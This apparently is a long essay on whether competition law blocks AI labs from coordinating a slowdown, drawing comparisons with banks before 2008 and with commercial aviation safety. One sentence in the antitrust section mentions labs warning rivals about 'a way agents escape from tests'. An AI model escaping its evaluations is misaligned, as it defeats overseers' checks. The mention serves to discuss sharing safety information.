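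Firms also used to have official guidelines on working with competitors, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2000. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article critical of the labs' cooperation, says that the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024 and that the agencies began consulting on a replacement in February 2026. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and competition lawyers were still asking for guidance on AI in November. The withdrawal matters more for joint research than for agreements to slow down, because the old guidelines offered "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to do harm but never for agreements that were illegal outright.

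Officials have offered some reassurance about narrower cooperation. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that told companies they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. A lab could rely on similar reasoning to warn its rivals about a flaw in a model or a way agents escape from tests. The statement is less useful for agreements on training budgets or release dates, because labs compete on both.

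### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei called for pacing, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (another name for xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the firms agreed to slow down, largely through the public endorsements of Amodei's essay on 12 September, and so made subscriptions less valuable. The suit also cites a statement that senior employees of several labs signed in July, acknowledging the pressure on each lab not to slow down alone.

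The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, since rivals do not break Section 1 merely by acting alike. They can quote Altman's statement that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", but he was writing about giving the public confidence in safety, not about a common speed. The weakness of the slowdown disappoints people who fear a catastrophe, but it helps the firms in court because they can point out that they kept releasing models after the essay.

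Most of the reported argument since then has been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision does not settle whether the firms made an illegal agreement.

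Firms now also face legal pressure to slow down. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 12 November, non-profit groups asked a California state court to freeze advanced AI development by the same four firms and Meta. If the groups won, the firms would slow down under a court order, without needing an agreement.

### Whether firms need an exemption

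Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let firms discuss their fears and plans, but might not let them sign a contract to slow down.

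Congress had already considered something narrower, a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured the exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year, before further negotiations. The bill was still unfinished in late November, when Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, described lawmakers' efforts to add limits on chip exports. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also criticised the idea, though he was giving a personal opinion, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

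The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports unattributed answers to this question from a panel of competition experts asked in November. Those against an exemption thought courts could already use the rule of reason to distinguish honest safety work from a cartel. One suggested that a standard-setting body could handle safety within existing law, and another preferred regulation because developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. A third warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that hurt competitors. In the 1980s, for example, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code, and won by four votes.

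On the other side, one respondent thought that any explicit coordination needed an exemption or official guidance, and feared "a slippery slope" without it. Another agreed that guidance was needed but disputed that existing law lets officials trade competition for safety. This respondent wrote that the engineers' case arguably forbids that trade and that competition agencies have no expertise in making it. The most common position was that firms should get guidance but no exemption.

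Guidance might be enough for shared testing, but it would be a weak basis for an agreement to slow down. An agency can promise not to sue, but it cannot stop subscribers from suing or tell a judge to ignore the engineers' case. If that case does rule out a safety defence, only Congress can give firms secure permission to slow down together. The experts who oppose an exemption have a stronger argument when they favour regulation instead, because a legal limit would make the agreement unnecessary.

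### What firms can do without one

Firms have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests, according to Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. The table applies the rules above to the main proposals. (The details of any real agreement could change the answer.)

| What the firms do | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| One firm slows down by its own decision | Lawful |
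| Firms warn each other about flaws, attacks and accidents | Generally lawful if they leave out commercial plans |
| Firms test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 | Generally lawful with the same precaution |
| Firms jointly ask Congress for a binding limit | Lawful, even if the limit would reduce competition |
| Firms write a common safety standard | Depends on its effects, especially on firms left out |
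| Firms agree to pause if a model fails a common test | Doubtful |
| Firms agree on release dates, speeds or caps on computing power | Probably illegal without an exemption |

Competition law also allows firms to watch and respond to each other. Two petrol stations do not break Section 1 by matching the prices on each other's signs if they have not agreed to do so. Two labs could keep to a safe pace as long as each saw the other doing it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. The legal risk rises when they start to negotiate. If a firm publicly offered to slow down for a month on condition that named rivals did too, officials might call it an invitation to collude. The FTC has challenged such invitations in other industries even when nobody accepted.

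Competition law makes it harder to assure each lab that its rivals are slowing down, because an evaluator who told labs about each other's training runs would be passing commercial plans between competitors. Reporting only whether each lab had met a published standard would be safer, but rivals might still not know how fast that lab was moving.

### A real obstacle, and a convenient one

Competition law is an obstacle to a binding contract. Courts will not enforce an illegal agreement, so if one lab broke its promise to slow down, the others could not sue it. The labs would lack the advantage Schelling saw in being open to a lawsuit, and firms in a prisoner's dilemma need that kind of enforcement most.

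The fear of legal trouble also seems sincere in at least one case. Felstead quotes a 2024 submission, made two years before Amodei's essay, in which Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allowed. He argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage useful cooperation. Executives also have personal reasons for caution, because the Sherman Act carries prison sentences of up to ten years. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for clear cases, however, such as secret price fixing.

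Damages alone are a less convincing excuse for someone who believes the danger is great. In Ikaxas's example, which assumes a 12 per cent chance of doom, winning is worth 1 to a firm, mutual restraint 0 and racing alone −0.2. If winning is worth $1 trillion, a firm would have to expect more than $200 billion in legal costs for racing alone to be better, over a hundred times the $1.8 billion in the subscribers' example.

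Competition law also does not explain why a firm will not slow down by itself. A lab that blames the law could show it is sincere by publishing a specific plan and asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. A refusal would show that the law was the obstacle. Approval would still leave the lab exposed to private lawsuits and would not restrain a rival that did not want to slow down.

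## How competition among banks led to a shared crisis

In July 2007, weeks before credit markets seized up, Charles Prince, the chief executive of the American bank Citigroup, described much the same bind as the heads of AI firms have. He told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". Many people took the remark as proof that bankers knew they were risking disaster.

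Prince explained himself to the official American inquiry into the crisis (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, *Interview of Charles O. Prince*, 2010). He had been talking about loans to private-equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money. Banks competed so hard for this business that the terms had become bad for lenders, but he thought no large bank could give it up alone. He said that if he had called his rivals and proposed that they all stop, lawyers would have told him he was going to jail.

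Citigroup's Chuck Prince asked regulators to order the banks to take fewer risks, but no order came. Naked Capitalism's blog post *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010) called for evidence of his request. Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, recalled in his memoirs that at a dinner for bank chiefs in June 2007, Prince asked whether officials could order the banks "not to take all these risks".

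Citigroup's worst losses, however, came from mortgages, which Prince said had nothing to do with his remark. CNNMoney reports that he left in November 2007 after $11 billion of new writedowns. According to HousingWire, he told the inquiry that $40 billion of top-rated securities on a $2 trillion balance sheet would not have caught his attention. His account suggests that competition made him feel unable to leave private-equity lending, though he knew the terms were poor, but that he did not know his bank was running a large risk in mortgages.

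### Why cautious banks fell behind

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first. Its leverage is the ratio of its assets to that capital. Suppose two banks each have $10 of capital, but one borrows much more than the other. Their assets earn 6 per cent in a good year and their debts cost 5 per cent.

| | Leverage of 10 to 1 | Leverage of 30 to 1 |
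|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10 | $10 |
| Borrowed money | $90 | $290 |
| Total assets | $100 | $300 |
| Profit in a good year | $1.50, or 15% of capital | $3.50, or 35% of capital |
| Capital left if assets lose 4% of their value | $6 | None, and lenders are $2 short |

If both banks retain their profits and maintain their leverage, the cautious bank's $10 grows to about $17 over four good years, and the bold bank's to about $33. The bold bank can then pay more for staff, offer clients cheaper loans and perhaps buy its rival. Prince told the inquiry in April 2010 that he could not tell his bankers Citigroup was sitting out and "expect to have any people left".

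The owners may prefer high leverage even if they see the danger, because they cannot lose more than their $10. In this example, they do better at 30 to 1 unless the chance of a crash in any year is above 25 per cent. Their lenders, or a government that protects the lenders, bear the rest of the loss.

Some real banks had leverage above 30 to 1. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the five largest American investment banks had leverage of up to 40 to 1 in 2007, by one measure, so a fall of less than 3 per cent in their assets could ruin them. The New York Times (2008) blamed a 2004 Securities and Exchange Commission rule change for letting such banks build up debt. But Congress's auditors later found that several of them had been more highly leveraged in 1998, which makes the rule change a doubtful explanation.

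Prince may also have exaggerated how trapped he was. Goldman Sachs began cutting its exposure to mortgages in December 2006, and JPMorgan Chase had largely avoided the most complicated mortgage securities. Both fared better in the crisis than Citigroup. Their caution helped them partly because the crash came soon enough. A bank that had left the mortgage business in 2003 would have watched its rivals profit for four years, and few chief executives could have kept their jobs that long while their banks earned half as much as competitors.

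### Why banks took the same risk

An official from George W. Bush's administration recalls in the Miller Center's oral history *The worst financial crisis since the Great Depression* that "all the big banks made the same bad bet". This seems odd at first, because a bank that survives while its rivals fail can take their customers and buy their assets cheaply.

One explanation is that governments rescue banks when many fail at once. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, modelled banks that borrow short-term to fund long-term investments. If their lenders refuse to renew the loans, the banks need cash immediately. A central bank can help by cutting interest rates, but low rates affect the whole economy and may encourage more reckless borrowing later. These side effects are largely the same whether the cut saves one bank or twenty, so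 a rescue is worthwhile only when many banks are in trouble.

Suppose a rescue costs the government 35 however many banks it saves, and each bank failure costs the country 10. The government will let three banks fail but will rescue four. A cautious bank earns 3 a year. A bank that gambles earns 5 in normal times, but there is a one-in-ten chance of a crash, in which it loses 40 without a rescue and breaks even with one. (The numbers are invented.)

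- If nobody else gambles, gambling is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 40, or 0.5, so the bank stays cautious.
- If three others gamble, a fourth gambler ensures a rescue. Gambling is then worth 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so the bank joins in.

As in a stag hunt, the banks may all be careful or all gamble. But each of these banks gambles because gambling is safer when the others do it too, and it would do so even if the banks didn't compete for customers. Farhi and Tirole call this collective moral hazard.

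The government would like to promise never to rescue any bank, but the banks will not believe it, because once four of them are failing, keeping the promise costs 40 and breaking it costs 35. Splitting large banks into smaller ones does not help in this model, because the government responds to the banks' combined losses. Farhi and Tirole recommend limiting short-term debt instead.

Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. When few banks fail, the survivors can buy them. When many fail, there are too few healthy buyers, so the regulator bails out some of the failed banks. A bank therefore copies its rivals' investments if being bailed out when they fail together is worth more than surviving to buy them cheaply. Small banks have a stronger incentive to herd, since a very large bank may expect help even if it fails alone.

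Governments do seem to treat banks this way. *Too many to fail* (Wenkemann, 2018) cites a study by Brown and Dinç of bank failures in large emerging markets during the 1990s, which found that governments were less likely to close or take over a bank when others were also weak. The American rescue of 2008 followed a similar course. Swagel (2009), who had worked at the Treasury, writes that officials drafted the main options in March 2008 but thought Congress was unlikely to approve them. Congress passed a $700 billion programme in October, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and the whole financial system was in danger.

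It is harder to show that banks planned on being rescued. Wenkemann notes that several German banks, many of them fairly small, made very similar investments in American mortgages. They may have been counting on a joint bailout or may just have trusted the same credit ratings. Rescue also offered shareholders little. Citigroup needed $45 billion from taxpayers, according to ABC News (2010), and the government came to own a third of the bank. The expectation of rescue probably mattered more before the crash, because lenders who think a government will protect them charge a risky bank less interest.

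### Whether the bankers knew

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, studied nearly a hundred American banks and found no sign that chief executives reduced their holdings in their own banks before the crisis. The average chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times his annual pay, and lost enormous sums. If bankers had knowingly gambled with other people's money, they should have protected their own by selling. Banks that paid more in options or cash bonuses did no worse than others.

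This is evidence against the idea that chief executives saw the disaster coming, but it is weaker evidence about whether they had good incentives. If anything, banks did somewhat worse when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders. The leverage example would lead us to expect this, since shareholders gain from risks whose worst losses fall on others.

Bhagat and Bolton, in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, put more blame on pay. They studied the chief executives of the 14 largest American financial institutions from 2000 to 2008, and found that these executives sold about 100 times as much stock, by value, as they bought on the open market. That ratio is weak evidence of foresight, because executives receive shares as pay and seldom need to buy any. A stronger point is that their earnings over the period exceeded their share losses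 in 2008 by $649 million, an average of about $46 million each, as Maclean's' *Another CEO scandal* reports. A chief executive could thus lose heavily in the crash and still come out ahead, which would have given him less reason for caution whether or not he expected a crash.

Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong looked at people closer to the mortgages in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014). They selected 400 managers, mostly from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference, who worked on securitisation, or bundling loans into securities for investors. They used public records to trace the managers' own home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock-market analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

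During the boom, the managers were more likely than the comparison groups to buy a second home or move to a more expensive one, and they did not sell their houses in anticipation of a crash. The cost of moving might explain why managers who expected a crash would keep their houses, but not why they would buy more. The study strongly supports the view that these managers believed in the boom, though most were middle managers and their chief executives may have thought differently.

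Competition could also have put people with mistaken beliefs in charge. A bank that shrank its mortgage business in 2004 had less use for people enthusiastic about mortgages, while its bolder rivals hired and promoted them. After several good years, the people running the largest mortgage businesses would have been disproportionately those who saw little danger, even if nobody had lied or changed their mind. The same could happen among AI firms that disagree about the risk.

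### Whether more competition makes banks riskier

Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that competition had made American banks reckless. For decades, the law had limited where banks could open branches and what interest they could pay. This made a banking licence valuable, and a bank that failed lost that value. Suppose a gamble would earn a bank $300 million but add 5 percentage points to its chance of failing. If the bank's future profits are worth $10 billion, the added risk costs it $500 million, so it refuses. If new competitors reduce those profits to $4 billion, the risk costs only $200 million, so it accepts. Consistent with this account, Keeley found that large American banks with more market power held more capital between 1970 and 1986, and that depositors with large uninsured sums accepted lower interest from them.

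John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló showed in 2005 that competition could instead make bank loans safer, because borrowers also choose how much risk to take. Suppose a company can run a safe project that earns $8 million a year on a $100 million loan. At 5 per cent interest, it can pay the bank and keep $3 million. If a bank with little competition charges 9 per cent, the safe project loses money, and the company has to try something riskier or not borrow. A bank with market power may therefore make riskier loans.

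David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two effects in 2010. Lower interest rates reduce defaults, but they also reduce what a bank earns on repaid loans, and those earnings help cover its losses. In their model, adding banks to a very concentrated market can make bank failure less likely at first, but adding more eventually makes it more likely.

The evidence is just as divided. Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin used the gradual removal of barriers between American states to measure competition, and found in 2017 that competition made banks riskier and less profitable. A year later, Martin Goetz studied the same deregulation and found that opening markets to competitors made banks more stable. In 2016, Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek had gathered 598 estimates from 31 studies and concluded that competition had little effect on stability on average.

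One difficulty is that deregulation changed several things at once. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes how large banks successfully pushed to remove barriers to growth as well as to competition. As a result, banks faced new rivals, and the largest banks also grew. This record gives little reason to be sure that having fewer AI firms would be safer. Keeley's argument applies to AI more easily than Boyd and De Nicoló's, because an AI firm with secure profits would also have more to lose in a disaster, but AI developers have no obvious counterpart to the borrowers whom high interest rates push into taking risks.

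### A common rule for rival banks

Banks had competed with thin capital long before 2008. When Mexico announced in 1982 that it could not pay its debts, several of the largest American banks had lent developing countries more than their capital could cover. The next year, Congress told regulators to make banks hold more capital. The banks objected that they would lose business to foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones, which held less, so Congress also told regulators to seek similar rules abroad.

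In January 1987 American regulators and the Bank of England published a joint proposal for measuring banks' capital. Because the two countries controlled access to the financial markets of New York and London, other governments had good reason to join the talks rather than face terms set without them. In July 1988 the central bank governors of the main industrial countries endorsed the Basel accord, named after the Swiss city where bank supervisors from these countries met. Its stated aims were to make international banks sounder and to reduce unequal competition among them.

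The accord required banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Ordinary business loans counted in full, so $100 of them needed $8 of capital. Home mortgages counted at half their value, so $100 of them needed $4. Bonds issued by the governments of rich countries needed none. A review that Patricia Jackson led for the Basel supervisors found that the average ratio at large banks rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996, although other pressures on banks may explain some of the increase.

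Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American officials wanted above all to shift costs on to Japanese banks. That motive is hard to separate from a concern for safety, because a rule that binds every bank also takes away an advantage held by those with the least capital. Critics have much the same suspicion about the AI firms' proposals. The accord suggests that a rule can serve its sponsors' interests and still make an industry somewhat safer.

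Banks soon found ways to take more risk for the same capital. One was to move assets into a conduit, a separate company that bought loans and securities with money borrowed for a few weeks at a time. The bank promised to lend to the conduit if investors stopped. The conduit had almost no capital of its own, and the bank needed far less for its promise than for holding the assets itself. Under American rules from 2004 it needed about a tenth as much, or $0.80 instead of $8 for $100 of business loans. Farhi and Tirole report that in January 2007 this kind of borrowing equalled 77 per cent of capital at Citibank and 201 per cent at the Dutch bank ABN Amro. When investors stopped lending that summer, the risk came back to the banks.

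After 2008 the supervisors closed many of these gaps with a new agreement, Basel III:

- Banks must hold shareholders' money worth at least 4.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, plus a further 2.5 per cent if they want to pay dividends and bonuses freely.
- The largest banks must hold more, because their failure would do more damage.
- Capital must equal at least 3 per cent of total exposure, however safe the assets look, which makes it harder to game the risk weights.
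- Banks must keep enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals, a rule in the spirit of Farhi and Tirole's advice.

American regulators set a common rule even for the business that Prince had complained about. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Proposed Leveraged Lending Guidance* (2012) led to joint guidance the next year, which discouraged banks from lending to companies already deep in debt. Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos later found that the most closely supervised banks cut back. Lenders outside the banking system took over much of the business, and borrowed more from banks to do it.

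Regulators have since begun to loosen the rules. In November 2025 American regulators relaxed the limit on total leverage for the largest banks, effective April 2026. They estimated that the change would lower required capital by less than 2 per cent at the parent companies, but by more than a quarter at their main banking subsidiaries. In December two of the three agencies behind the leveraged-lending guidance withdrew it. Britain had already postponed the last part of Basel III until 2027, partly because it did not know what the United States would do, and the European Union delayed its rules on trading for similar reasons. Regulators were now competing as well as banks, each reluctant to burden its own industry more than the others did.

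### What carries over to AI

Basel shows that fierce competitors can operate under a common limit, and that two governments can start one if they control markets that everyone needs. It also suggests how AI firms might respond to a limit. A cap on computing power, for example, could push research towards more efficient methods and towards developers too small to be covered. Regulators would have to keep revising the cap, as they did with bank capital requirements, and would face the same pressure to relax it as memories of the last accident faded.

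The risk from an AI system would also be harder to measure than the risk from a bank. Bank supervisors disagree about how to weight a bank's assets for risk, but they can count its capital and have long records of loans that went bad. Nobody has a comparable record of dangerous AI systems.

The evidence on beliefs applies only partly to AI firms. The mortgage managers whom Cheng and his colleagues studied seem to have expected no crash, so they are a better guide to AI developers who see little danger. Several heads of AI firms say openly that they fear a catastrophe, and their position is closer to Prince's in private-equity lending.

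Collective moral hazard arises only if someone might rescue the firms. A government could save AI firms from bankruptcy, and might be more willing to if many of them had borrowed too much for data centres at the same time. It might also be unable to punish them. If one firm's product caused serious damage, officials could shut the firm down and let its customers move to rivals. But if all the leading products had the same flaw and much of the economy relied on them, shutting them all down might do more harm than the flaw. That would give firms a reason to copy each other's risks, as banks do in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model. No government could bail firms out of a catastrophe that destroyed the government too, so the hope of rescue cannot explain why firms would run that risk.

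The banking system also survived its crises, so supervisors could learn what they had missed and act on it. The Basel supervisors first met after a German bank failed in 1974, agreed on a capital rule after the debt crisis of the 1980s, and tightened it after 2008. AI firms and their regulators could likewise learn from accidents on the scale of the attack on Hugging Face, or much worse ones, but not from a disaster that nobody survived.

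## How commercial aviation became safe

Airlines and aircraft makers compete as hard as banks do, yet flying has become safer in every decade since the late 1960s. In 2024, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured the improvement by comparing passenger deaths with passenger boardings. Passengers were about 39 times safer in the latest period than in the first, according to MIT News. The earlier figures in the table come from *MIT* (newmobility.news, 2024).

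| Period | Boardings for each passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, counted four fatal accidents on about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures, down from 0.27 the year before. The four accidents killed 387 people, 260 of them in a single accident. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counts differently and found eight. One crash can change a year's figures, so longer periods are a better guide. IATA's fatal accident rate fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025 (Transportation Today, *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*, 2026).

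More reliable engines, flight simulators and alarms that warn pilots of high ground explain much of the long-run improvement in safety, but airlines needed a reason to pay for them. They might have paid because passengers avoid dangerous carriers, because governments required it, or because they learned from each other's accidents which equipment was worth buying.

### What a crash costs an airline

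An airline that considers only its own finances will spend on safety until another dollar of prevention saves less than a dollar in expected crash costs. Savage starts his economic model of the industry from this rule in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*. Suppose a crash would cost an airline $100 million, and better pilot training costs $50 a flight. If the training cuts the chance of a crash by one in a million per flight, it saves an average of $100 a flight and the airline buys it. If it cuts the chance by only one in four million, it saves $25 and the airline doesn't. But if the crash would also cost passengers and their families $1 billion, the less effective training would save the airline, passengers and families a combined $275 a flight.

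Passengers could close the gap by avoiding airlines that crash. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared airlines' traffic after serious accidents with the traffic expected without them. They found little or no effect before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Savage puts the loss at 10 to 15 per cent of a single month's traffic.

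Investors did not punish crashes heavily either. Moses and Savage report in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* that Borenstein and Zimmerman found an airline's share value fell by an average of $4.5 million after a crash, while the temporary loss of traffic cost an average-sized jet airline about $40 million in revenue. Even the larger figure is only about $120 million in today's money, whereas a crash that kills 100 people costs $1 billion if each life is valued at $10 million, as American agencies now do.

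Share prices might fall more after crashes that were the airline's fault than an average over all crashes suggests. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney compared crashes that were the airline's fault with those that were not, and found that share prices fell significantly only after the first kind. The policy magazine *Regulation* (1987) described research with the same design, in which crashes caused by pilot error cost an airline 2.4 per cent of its share value, or $7.3 million, and other crashes cost it nothing. Investors seem to have distinguished carelessness from bad luck, though the penalty was small. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein doubt that these losses work as a penalty at all, and attribute the large movements in share prices after accidents to short-term trading.

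In *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, Chalk (1987) estimated that a fatal crash that cast doubt on an aircraft's structure cost its manufacturer $21.3 million on average, and that lawsuits and regulation could not explain the whole loss.

Savage thinks the market does so little for safety because passengers cannot tell which mainstream airlines are safer. Crashes are too rare to rank airlines by, and even professionals struggle to judge how much a given training or maintenance programme reduces risk. An airline that advertised its safety might only remind people that aircraft crash. But passengers can recognise a notoriously bad airline, which Savage gives as one reason airlines have not all fallen to the lowest profitable level of safety.

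### Cheaper fares after 1978

Until 1978 a federal board controlled American airlines' fares and routes. Congress then let airlines compete on both, but kept the safety rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The change is a rough test of whether stronger competition makes an industry more dangerous when all firms must still follow the same safety rules.

Savage (1999) found that the fatality rate on jet airlines kept falling after deregulation. The overall accident rate dropped sharply in the 1960s and 1970s but stayed level from 1980, mainly because safety technology had stopped changing much. Flight Safety Foundation (1991) reported steady improvement from 1980 to 1984, which it credited partly to training introduced in the 1970s, but an abrupt reversal from 1985 to 1989. Fatal crashes were rare enough by then that a few could change a five-year figure, and the reversal did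 not last.

Deregulation also made it easier for airlines to lose money, and an airline short of money may cut maintenance. Nancy Rose tested this in 1990 with records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Savage reports that when an airline's operating margin fell from average to one standard deviation below average, roughly the level of a bad year, its accident rate rose by an estimated 7.5 per cent. Barnett finds that flying becomes about 7 per cent safer each year, so a bad year offset roughly one year of progress. The relationship held only for small and medium-sized airlines, and a Canadian study of similar data found that the more profitable small airlines had more accidents.

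New airlines were a clearer danger. Savage found that those entering the American market in the early 1990s were noticeably less safe than established airlines, although entrants in the early 1980s had not been. The best known was ValuJet, a low-fare airline that began flying in 1993. In February 1996, FAA staff suggested that the agency reconsider ValuJet's licence to fly, but it had not acted by May, when a ValuJet aircraft caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA then grounded the airline for the summer. ValuJet later bought a smaller company, AirTran, and took its name, which suggests that passengers remembered the crash. Congress responded to the crash by removing the promotion of air travel from the FAA's duties.

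Price competition and improving safety can therefore coexist under a common rule. The American experience does not reveal what would have happened without one.

### Rules that the industry asked for

American aviation had almost no federal safety rules in the early 1920s. Anyone could buy a surplus military aircraft and sell rides, and stunt fliers who toured the country crashed often. Aircraft makers and would-be airlines thought the public would not accept flying as ordinary transport while this went on, so they lobbied for regulation. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, write traffic rules and investigate accidents.

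The companies had a commercial motive to support safety rules, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect. A careful operator could not protect its reputation while careless ones frightened customers, and a rule that bound everyone removed that problem. Such a rule also raised costs for careless operators, whose business careful ones wanted.

The government issued its first certificate for an aircraft design in 1927. Today, a manufacturer needs one certificate for the design and another for its factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own before it can carry passengers. Because manufacturers cannot sell an aircraft without certification, Airbus cannot reach customers ahead of Boeing by skipping a required test.

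Accident investigation took longer to become independent. Under the 1926 Act, the department that wrote the rules and ran the navigation beacons also decided who was to blame for a crash. After a senator died in an airliner crash in 1935, Congress accused the department of clearing itself of blame. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American crashes today, has been fully separate from the regulator since 1975. It cannot order anyone to make changes, and the law bars plaintiffs from using its conclusions in suits for damages, so companies have less reason to obstruct it.

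An independent investigation also gives its findings to a firm's competitors. In 1952 the British company de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service years ahead of its rivals. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators put a whole aircraft in a water tank, raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the cabin burst, and traced the failure to metal fatigue. They published their findings, and de Havilland's rivals used them. A redesigned Comet began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958, but the larger Boeing 707 started the same service within weeks, and Boeing took most of the market.

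### Why rivals tell each other their mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but few pilots wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend them. In 1976 the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power to punish anybody. NASA removes names before it publishes a report, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. The scheme has since collected more than two million reports.

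Airlines have a commercial reason to join in. In Taiwan, Savage notes, an airline that crashed lost about 22 per cent of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, and its rivals temporarily lost 5 per cent of theirs. If five equal airlines served the market, four rivals would together lose 20 units of traffic for every 22 that the airline at fault lost. (The effect is not always negative. Some American research on share prices suggests that passengers also switch to rivals on the same routes.)

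An airline also loses very little by sharing a warning. Since passengers cannot see small differences in safety, it would win almost no customers by keeping a hazard secret, and it could lose many if that hazard caused a rival to crash. In the terms used earlier, T is below R, so the airlines are not in a prisoner's dilemma. They mainly need a neutral body to hold the information and a promise that nobody will use it against them. A report of a misleading chart contains no prices or plans, so it raises few problems under competition law.

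In the late 1990s the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members studied past crashes, ranked possible remedies by how many deaths each would prevent, and agreed to adopt the best. They aimed to cut the American fatality rate by 80 per cent between the mid-1990s and 2007, and the team later claimed a fall of 83 per cent. According to Barnett's figures, in slides published by the research consortium NEXTOR (2019), a passenger's chance of dying on an American airline flight fell by 95 per cent, from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–1996 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–2015.

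The team was not responsible for all of the improvement. The later figure is based on very few crashes, and the FAA required some of the same remedies, including alarms that warn pilots of high ground. Newer aircraft made flying safer in other countries too.

Shared data is also useless unless somebody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The safety board then found 85 occasions since late 2021 on which a helicopter and an airliner had come dangerously close near that airport. The helicopter route had stayed open even though the records of these incidents were available.

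### How the 737 MAX passed inspection

Aircraft makers, unlike airlines, compete over features that safety rules directly affect, such as how soon a new model is ready and how much it costs to train pilots for it. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with new engines designed to burn about 15 per cent less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks Boeing decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design that first flew in 1967, because it could deliver the updated jet sooner.

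The larger engines sat further forward and tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

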